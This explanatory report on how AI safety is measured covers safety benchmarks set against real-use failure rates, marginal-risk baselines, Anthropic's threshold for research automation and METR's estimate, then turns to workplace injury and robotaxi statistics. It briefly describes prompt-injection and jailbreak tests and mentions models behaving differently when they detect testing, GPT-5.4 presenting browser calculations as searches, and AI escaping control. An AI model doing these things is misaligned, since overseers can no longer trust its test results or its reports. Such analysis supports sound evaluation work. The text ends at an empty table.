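The May update fixed most of the failures on sexual content. Readers can be fairly confident of this because the prompts and the grader were the same for every version. Part of the improvement disappeared when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the updated model. OpenAI found that the drops in the gore and sexual content scores between June and August were statistically significant, though it has a separate filter to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users.

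A repair may also work only on the kind of prompt that the developer trained on. One of OpenAI's tests measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. GPT-5.1 Instant resisted 56.1% of the attacks and GPT-5.2 Instant resisted 99.2%. OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.4 card that the test attacks came from the same data it used for training, so the scores don't show how well a model resists new kinds of attack. By September 2026 recent models were scoring near the maximum, and OpenAI dropped the test.

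OpenAI made more of an effort to separate the test from the training data for GPT-6 Astra. Half the prompts in its fixed test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) came from an attacking model that had played no part in producing the training data. Astra refused a high proportion of them, which is better evidence of general resistance. But the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI says it therefore expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse, so Astra's lead over them on this test somewhat exaggerates the improvement.

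### Failures in real conversations

A random sample of real conversations contains each type of request about as often as users make it, so the failure rate on the sample is an estimate of the failure rate in use. The difficulty is that a new model has no real conversations before its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's way round this:

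1. Draw a random sample of conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Have another model grade these answers according to fixed instructions.
4. After the release, grade a sample of the new model's real answers in the same way and compare the two rates.

They applied the method to four GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. This also let them compare the models' failures on the challenging prompts from OpenAI's system cards with those the grader found in use.

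| Category | Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Failures on challenging prompts | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| | Failures per 100,000 answers in use | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | Failures on challenging prompts | 11.4% | 16.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| | Failures per 100,000 answers in use | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | Failures on challenging prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
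| | Failures per 100,000 answers in use | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| All nine categories | Average failures on challenging prompts | 7.7% | 11.4% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| | Total failures per 100,000 answers in use | 195 | 233 | 225 | 274 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the average failure rate on the challenging prompts fell by about a sixth, while the total failure rate in use rose by about 40%. That total counts an answer twice if it breaks the rules in two categories. On hate, GPT-5.4 failed on about a third as many challenging prompts as GPT-5.1, but the two models produced hateful answers at almost the same rate in use. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not show any change.

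The increase from 225 to 274 failures per 100,000 in real use doesn't prove that the models became less safe, since users may have started to ask for different things. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answered the same past conversations, the totals were 222 and 208, so GPT-5.4 did slightly better. Errors in this simulation could also explain why its results differ from those in real use. A failure rate in use depends on both the model and its users, so researchers have to hold the conversations fixed to measure the model alone.

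A score on hard prompts also can't be converted into a rate in use with a constant factor. For hate, the failure rate on the hard prompts was about 1,000 times the rate in use for GPT-5 but only about 120 times for GPT-5.2. OpenAI does, however, use a constant factor for another test, which measures whether a model gives more stereotyped answers to users with male or female names. The company chose over 600 prompts on which an old model, GPT-4o-mini, showed the most bias, and divides each new model's result by ten to allow for the prompts' difficulty. Dividing by ten would understate the bias of a new model whose biases appear on different prompts.

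### How much better is a random sample?

Williams and colleagues checked how often each method correctly predicted whether a type of failure would become more or less common with the next model. In the 13 cases where the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts gave the right direction 7 times and the simulation 12 times. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the perfect scores implied no change. In the other ten cases, the challenging prompts were right 7 times and the simulation 9 times, a difference that could easily be luck with so few cases.

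Predicting the actual rate is harder. Before GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI estimated that 46.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4. Across all their predictions, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the grader found 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce.

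On average, the simulation was no better at predicting GPT-5.4's rates than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. But it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The evidence is a little weaker than a prediction made wholly in advance, because the team revised its registered forecasts after the release, before seeing the results, and corrected two mistakes after seeing them. OpenAI was also testing its own method with its own graders.

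A random sample has other limits as well:

- It can't measure rare failures. OpenAI says that its method can't be expected to detect behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million will probably miss it, so developers still need prompts that deliberately look for the worst cases.
- It goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rates for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than they did between one model and the next, though OpenAI's adjustments to the models after release may account for some of this.
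- It covers only part of the traffic. The study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data.

The two kinds of test can give conflicting results for the same model. On the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on sexual content, scoring 94.8% against 94.4%. But in the simulation, OpenAI found 40% more violations, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. OpenAI judged that the rate was still low enough for release. Chance may explain part of the rise, because OpenAI compared many categories without correcting for the number of comparisons.

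In the same card, OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about a seventh of the 63.4 that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, but the difference isn't reliable evidence of improvement. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much in the meantime that it couldn't fairly check even its forecasts for GPT-5.5, the model in between. Rates from random samples therefore depend on a stable method just as much as benchmark scores do.

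Outside auditors can't draw a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, but WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, is a useful substitute. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models answer 100,000 of these conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the results correctly predicted which would have the lower failure rate in use, where guessing would be right half the time. The estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's own recent data.

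Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes any test score a less reliable guide to their behaviour in use.

### Grading a model against other models

A safety score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024, grades each chatbot relative to a reference system. The reference combines results from some of the safest small models whose weights anyone could download when MLCommons set the standard. Only the top grade has an absolute threshold. The last two columns of the table show what the grades mean for two invented references.

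| Grade | Rule | If the reference fails 2% of the time | If the reference fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fails less than 0.1% of the time | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's rate | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's rate | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's rate | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
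| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's rate | Over 6% | Over 3% |

A chatbot that fails 2% of the time is graded Good against the first reference but only Fair against the second, although its answers haven't changed. If MLCommons moves the reference as the industry improves, a fall from Good to Fair may mean only that other models got better. If it keeps the reference fixed, more and more chatbots will get the top grades.

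In either case, a grade of Good means only that a chatbot is about as safe as the reference on this set of hazardous prompts. That helps a customer choose between products, but a regulator can't tell from it whether the failure rate is acceptable.

### Safety or general ability?

A safety score may also rise because models have become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety, Richard Ren and colleagues gave each model a single capability score based on ordinary ability tests. They then measured how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it. The correlations were strong for some benchmarks, at around 0.8 for tests of truthfulness and moral judgement. Others were only weakly related to capability, and on tests of dangerous knowledge more capable models did worse because they knew more.

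A safety test with a 0.8 correlation with capability can still be useful. A model that knows more probably says fewer false things, which benefits its users whatever the reason. But the test gives little evidence that a developer's safety work has achieved anything, because the score would have risen anyway as the model became more capable. Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability.

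The correlation also depends on which models a researcher includes. Very weak models misunderstand the questions and score badly on almost any test, so including them makes the test look like a measure of ability. Among recent leading models, the correlation can disappear. OpenAI's models became much more capable from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but their average on the Production Benchmarks rose by about 4 points and then lost more than half of that gain. Five models from one company are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that a test set built from real failures measures something other than general ability, even if that isn't the failure rate in use.

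Later criticism has focused more on what the benchmarks contain. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks in which 94% disclosed some uncertainty about their labels. People often disagree about whether an answer is harmful, so two graders may give the same model different scores.

### Why developers leave old tests unchanged

Safety tests go out of date in ways that most ability tests do not, because the harms change. One benchmark developer told Li and colleagues about the recent spread of bad advice on weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older set of prompts wouldn't include. Another said that online communities keep finding new ways to evade the safeguards that identify harmful content.

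Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. Only one updated his benchmark regularly. He expected AI companies to absorb any published prompt into their training data almost immediately, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he released. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to do so.

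Their main reasons were a lack of incentive and the time and money required. One had planned to maintain his benchmark but didn't because he never found out whether anybody was using it. Another, who worked on mental health, said an update would need new data, which was hard to get in his field. He had already needed several rounds of labelling and long group discussions to get clinical experts to agree on what counted as harm.

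The interviewers recruited these five through their own contacts and social media, so the result can't show what proportion of all safety benchmarks go without updates. But the reasons are plausible and would apply to most academic projects. The developers were well aware of the problem. Li and colleagues tried to keep the conversation on changes in the meaning of harm, but the participants kept returning to leaked prompts, saturation and Goodhart's law.

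The participants who worked in industry evaluated their own companies' systems with internal tests, not published benchmarks. They continually revised these tests using logs, user complaints and deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. Such tests are much more likely to keep up with real use, but companies rarely share them, so outsiders usually can't check the results.

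## Should AI risk be compared with the world before AI or the world now?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge how much danger it would add, for example by making it easier to carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Nobody can measure the total danger well, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much evidence. Most leading companies therefore look at marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the new model and the risk in some baseline situation. The baseline is also a comparison population, made up of the tools an attacker could already use.

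*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides these baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is the risk that would exist without modern AI, for example with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline is the risk given the AI models already available, including the most dangerous ones. The pre-AI baseline is fixed, whereas the post-AI baseline rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous model.

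Suppose testers give beginners a difficult hacking exercise. With the tools of 2023, 10% complete it. With today's best public models 24% do, and with the new model 26%. The new model adds 2 percentage points to the post-AI baseline and 16 to the pre-AI baseline. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one needs to know which baseline it uses. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not specify the baseline consistently.

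### Ten releases that each add 10%

Suppose the risk of a certain kind of attack was 0.1% a year before modern AI. A rule allows any release that raises the current risk by no more than 10%, and every release uses the full allowance. After n releases, the risk is 0.1% × 1.1ⁿ a year.

| Releases | Yearly risk | Multiple of the starting risk | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 1.0 | |
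| 1 | 0.110% | 1.1 | 0.010 points |
| 10 | 0.259% | 2.6 | 0.024 points |
| 24 | 0.985% | 9.8 | 0.090 points |

Every release passes, although the last one alone adds almost as much risk as there was at the start. If the rule had capped total risk at twice the pre-AI level, the eighth release would have failed.

Part of the problem is that the allowance is a percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If each release could add at most 0.01 percentage points, 24 releases could raise the yearly risk to 0.34%, rather than 0.985%. The risk would still have more than tripled without any release breaking the rule.

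The calculation is a worst case. Many releases add no risk, and users abandon old models for new ones, so the risks don't simply add up. Better defences may also reduce the total. The main exception is models with open weights, which anyone can download. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can quickly withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall weights once they are released. It warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk.

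Small increases are also hard to detect. If a test can't distinguish a 10% rise from no rise, 24 developers could each report in good faith that their model made no measurable difference. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with older safety-critical industries, most of which use a stable baseline to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

### The case for the present-day baseline

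A developer deciding whether to release a model today can't undo earlier releases. If attackers can already download three models as capable as the new one, withholding it would deprive ordinary users of its benefits and hardly slow the attackers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument for open models that only reproduce capabilities already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. It would reserve the most intensive testing for releases that go beyond the best closed models, and require much less testing of those well behind them. Developers could not make that distinction with a pre-AI baseline, because even a mediocre model may now be far ahead of anything available in 2023.

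The argument is sound but incomplete, because the result depends on the order of release. If two companies have equally dangerous models, the first to release adds all the danger, and the second, a week later, adds almost none. A company can therefore improve its result by waiting for a rival to go first. It might even include in the comparison the models it expects rivals to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

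Some dangers, such as an AI system escaping human control, can't exist without AI. Their pre-AI risk is zero, so a percentage increase over it is undefined. For cyberattacks and other older dangers, researchers can estimate what the risk would be without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does so from historical rates, past incidents and the judgement of experts in each field.

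A post-AI baseline is the right one for deciding what a single release would change, but a rule that uses only this baseline does not limit the total change across releases. Testers who already compare a new model with current ones could add a group limited to older tools and report both differences, as in the hacking exercise. Regulators could then set a limit on each difference.

### What the companies compare with

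The leading companies have not agreed on a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), collects the relevant passages from published safety frameworks. The table shows some of them alongside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

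| Framework | What a model is compared with | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, biological weapons | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed |
| OpenAI, April 2025, AI research | What its own researchers could do in 2024 | Fixed |
| Anthropic, July 2026, new biological or chemical weapons | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Fixed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, security levels | Other public models with weaker security | Moving |
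| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools, including open-weight models | Moving |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Other public research or existing tools, such as internet search | Probably moving |
| Meta, February 2025 | The same world without this particular model | Moving |

The fixed dates set different baselines. The public had no chatbots like ChatGPT in 2021 but had GPT-4 by 2023, so Anthropic's baseline already includes any help that GPT-4 gave. OpenAI's researchers could use AI coding assistants by 2024, so their output that year is only loosely a pre-AI baseline. A model might therefore count as a large advance on 2021 and a smaller one on 2023. But because both dates are fixed, the difference between the two baselines stays the same.

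Taken literally, Meta's rule is the most permissive. A model reaches its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two models could each enable the same attack, removing one would still leave the attack possible, so neither would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

They compare this argument to a similar defence in law. Suppose a man works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the man would have developed cancer even without working in that mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be liable for a harm they had all helped to cause.

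### When a competitor takes fewer precautions

Even a company with a fixed threshold may relax its safeguards because of what a competitor does. OpenAI's framework allows this if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

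Anthropic broadened its clause over time. Williams and colleagues found that its first policy, of September 2023, made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. The reason given was that Anthropic would then add only a small amount of risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate.

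In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped promising to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Version 3.4 keeps this approach but adds conditions. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve it. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the danger from everyone else's, so readers would get something close to both the absolute risk and the added risk.

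All these clauses assume that a developer can match a careless rival without making the world more dangerous. Williams and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. The developer would first have to know how capable the rival's model is, and it already struggles to judge how capable its own is. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025, it was still unsure whether the model needed them. The developer would also have to know how good the rival's safeguards are, but rivals keep some of them secret and outsiders can't detect all of them from a model's behaviour.

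Even with perfect information, the total risk would stay the same only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, attackers would have to know about the more dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no advantage from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, since models have different strengths.

The number of accidents depends on the number of users. Suppose company A has 100 million users and its chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice to one in a million of them. Company B has 20 million users and a rate of five in a million. Each chatbot harms 100 people. If A relaxes its safeguards to B's level, its rate is still no worse than its competitor's, but it now harms 500 people, and the total for both companies rises from 200 to 600.

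European transport regulation also uses a moving baseline. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing one. The safest available practice always sets that baseline, whereas under the AI companies' clauses a less careful competitor can lower the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers.

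### The EU's reference models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code appears to let a company consider open models when deciding how well to protect its own model from theft. They found it less clear whether the company may do the same for safety measures, such as those that stop a model from helping with an attack.

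The Code also reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison. The new model must not create materially different dangers or score more than negligibly higher on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities.

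A chain of such comparisons could reproduce the problem of the ten releases on a smaller scale. Suppose a difference of up to 2% counts as negligible. If each model can be 2% more dangerous than the one before it, the tenth model after model A can be 22% more dangerous than A. If companies must compare every model with A, no model can be more than 2% more dangerous than A.

The Code appears to rule out the simplest chain, because a model that skipped part of the assessment by comparison with A has not completed the full process and so can't be a reference for others. A company could still put a slightly more dangerous model through the full assessment and then use it as a reference, but it would first have to show that the model's risk was acceptable in itself, which a chain of comparisons never requires. The Code is looser about models that were already on the market. They can serve as references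 without an assessment under the Code, as long as there is no good reason to think their risks unacceptable, so in effect the Code has a post-AI baseline fixed in mid-2025.

### Twice as fast as what?

Risk thresholds can also refer to the speed of progress. If AI systems greatly accelerate AI research, dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic has therefore set a threshold for the automation of research and has reworded it twice since February 2026.

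| Version | A model or its developers cross the threshold if |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February | a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April | progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July | progress is twice as fast as that, and also twice the fastest extended pace Anthropic has seen without such help |

Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also require that automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling. Under both versions, the threshold is also met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

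Anthropic's February wording had a fixed baseline, but readers saw that it could mean either doubling progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers (Anthropic, 2026). The company meant the first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains the difference with an example. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as nine times as much computing power. Two years at that pace have the effect of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so progress has doubled when that increase happens in one year. Doubling the yearly increase to 18-fold would fall far short, because this kind of progress multiplies from year to year.

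AI tools help mainly with the algorithms. If computing power keeps tripling each year, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. That is three years' progress in one, since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, because doubling the input to research doesn't necessarily double the output.

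Anthropic presented the April change as a clarification, though it conceded in its changelog that some of it was substantive. In particular, the company had replaced a baseline of past years with an estimate of what would be happening now without AI. This estimate accounts for changes in hardware and investment, but nobody can observe what it estimates.

The April wording handled one case badly. Suppose that without AI, progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI's help has kept it steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, although it hasn't accelerated. Anthropic doesn't want to count this as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement. In the July version, it therefore added a comparison with the past, over at least three generations of models.

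The addition is reasonable, but it makes the threshold harder to reach. Luck probably contributes to the fastest stretch in any record, just as it did to the worst camera sites. The company also has to decide when AI's help became significant. If it chooses too late a date, the baseline may include a period that AI had already accelerated, which would make it too high.

### METR's estimate at Anthropic

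In November 2026 METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress after spending 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

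Part of the evidence was an index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

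The estimate also depended on which models METR could see. Anthropic's own figure, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, had been 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer models that the company hadn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that from the public models alone one could still have argued that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.)

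A doubling by METR's measure isn't necessarily a doubling by Anthropic's, because the baselines differ. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would now be 1.2. The new pace is only about 1.7 times that, which falls short of Anthropic's first condition. The second condition compares the new pace with the fastest extended pace on record, and METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If an earlier extended period had a pace of 1.25, the new pace would be only 1.6 times as fast.

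The true ratio could also be higher. AI tools probably gave some help before October 2025, so METR's baseline period may be slightly too fast to represent research without AI. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is also much wider than the difference between 1.6 and 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had apparently already crossed the threshold.

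Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects, so a forecast could meet that part of the threshold while the observed ratio was still below 2. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a 5 November statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much, and he promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

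Outsiders can check little of METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This concern is plausible, since faster rivals would increase the risk that METR was measuring. But METR had concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, so the public can't rely on the company's account alone.

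### Finding people who still work without AI

A more direct way to measure AI's effect on research would be to compare people who use it with people who don't. Asking people to imagine the difference doesn't work well. Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive, when METR estimated that the company's overall progress had sped up by a factor of about 2. Individual productivity and company progress are different quantities, but METR still regarded the staff's answers as very weak evidence. It had been just as sceptical of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, criticising the sample size and the framing of the questions, and citing its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers (METR, 2026).

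A randomised trial in early 2025 had given METR good reason for this. It asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, 246 in all, and then decided at random which ones they could do with AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

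That result applies to a small group and to tools that are long out of date, so it is weak evidence about today's models. It is still useful as a warning about self-reports. The programmers were wrong even about the direction of the effect, and only a comparison with the tasks they did without AI could show this.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but its comparison of work with and without AI became less reliable. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do about half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks for the same reason. The data suggested that AI now saved time, about 18% for programmers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true savings were probably larger and announced in February 2026 that it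 would change the trial's design.

Missing tasks can greatly reduce the measured time savings from AI. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. The programmer leaves 30 of the 50 tasks AI helps with out of the study, because doing them by hand would be tedious. On the remaining 70, AI saves 100 hours out of 700, or 14%. Random assignment can't correct this because the programmer removed the tasks before assignment.

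Researchers could choose the tasks so that programmers can't hold any back, but the work would then be less like a programmer's normal job. They could also pay more for work without AI, but that still might not attract the people who rely on AI most. Neither change would restore the way programmers worked in 2023. Those who have delegated most of their coding to AI for two years may be slower without it than they used to be, in which case a comparison with them would exaggerate AI's benefit over the way people worked before.

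Tests of dangerous capabilities face the same difficulty. A company that wants to compare its model with the tools of 2021 has to find volunteers who will do without AI, and even an ordinary web search now often returns an AI-written answer. The company can limit a control group to an archived set of documents and old software, or run a preserved model from 2023. But the volunteers will still know whatever they have learned from newer systems.

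## When does a lower incident rate mean fewer incidents?

Once a technology is in use, people can also judge its safety by counting what goes wrong. The comparison population is then a record of events, such as a company's injuries last year or the crashes of human drivers. No such record is complete, so a reported rate mixes the danger itself with the way people record it:

reported rate = (true events × share detected × share reported × share counted) / exposure

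The share reported is the proportion of detected events that somebody reports. The share counted depends on classification, the rules for which reports belong in the total. Exposure is the amount of activity that could have led to an event, such as hours worked or miles driven.

Suppose a factory has 100 injuries in each of two years, and workers report 80% of them in the first year and 60% in the second. Recorded injuries fall by 25%, from 80 to 60, even though the actual number of injuries stayed the same. In the identity for measured change, the whole fall counts as a change in recording.

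A perfectly recorded incident rate can also fall while the number of incidents rises. If a company's injuries rise from 100 to 150 while its working hours double, its injury rate per hour falls by 25%. Someone deciding whether to work there should look at the rate, while the local hospital needs to know the number of injuries.

### Injuries at work

American companies usually measure safety by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR):

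TRIR = recordable cases × 200,000 / hours worked

The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is the number of recordable cases per 200,000 hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about that many hours a year, so the rate is roughly the number of cases per 100 employees. A case is recordable if, for example, the injury needs medical treatment beyond first aid. A cut that needs four stitches counts as much as a death. According to *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021), TRIR has been the main measure of safety performance for nearly 50 years.

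A site with 5 cases in a million hours has a rate of 1.0 per 200,000 hours. If injuries happen independently, the 95% interval around that rate runs from about 0.3 to 2.3. A site that averages 5 cases per million hours and works a million hours a year will record 2 or fewer cases in about one year in eight, for a rate of 0.4 or less, and 8 or more about as often, for a rate of at least 1.6. A manager could therefore earn a bonus one year and a reprimand the next even though the site is no more or less dangerous.

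A company would need about 384 cases to estimate its incident rate to within 10%. At a rate of 1.0, that many cases would take 77 million working hours, or a year's work by about 38,000 people.

Hallowell and colleagues analysed 17 years of data covering trillions of working hours and concluded that recordable injuries are "almost entirely random". They found no discernible link between the recordable injury rate and deaths, and judged the rate invalid for nearly all practical comparisons between companies, projects or teams. In its summary of the work, Construction Management adds that nobody should use short-term changes in the rate to judge whether a safety measure has worked.

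"Random" here describes how the counts vary and doesn't mean that injuries have no causes or that precautions are useless. The failure to find a link between injury rates and deaths is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because deaths are so rare at any one company that chance could hide a moderate link. But a company whose injury rate falls has no good reason to assume that its risk of a fatal accident has fallen too.

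Pressure to lower the rate adds a bias that more hours of data can't remove. In a survey reported in *Workplace Safety and Health* (US Government Accountability Office, 2009), more than a third of health practitioners who treat injured workers said they had been pressured to give insufficient treatment so that the employer would not have to record the injury. Such treatment changes how an injury is classified, even though everyone involved knows about it. The consultancy Exponent (2023) lists both this kind of "case management" and under-reporting among the rate's flaws.

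The evidence against bonuses is more mixed. *Safety, incentives, and the reporting of work-related injuries among union carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentices. Fewer than half said workers on their site reported injuries all or most of the time. Reporting was half as common where employers disciplined people who got hurt, but the survey found little other evidence that incentive schemes affected reporting. Because it relied on the apprentices' own accounts, it can't rule out an effect of bonuses. Still, it suggests that fear of punishment is the bigger problem.

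### Waymo's human benchmark

Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, compares its cars with human drivers, whose crashes reach the record by a different route. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires robotaxi operators to report even some minor crashes, whereas human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo builds its human benchmark in four steps:

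1. It takes police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. It counts the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a count of crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are beside a fleet that counts each of its own cars.
3. It corrects injury crashes for under-reporting. If the police know of only 68% of them, dividing by 0.68 raises the benchmark by 47%.
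4. It weights each part of a county by the miles that Waymo's cars drive there.

Adjusting for where the cars drive can make a large difference. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with 4.8, the average human drivers would have if they drove there as often. If the robotaxi's own rate is 1.5, it has 69% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have on the same streets. Comparing it with 2.8 would show only 46% fewer.

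Waymo's results through June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The rates are injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Area | Million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
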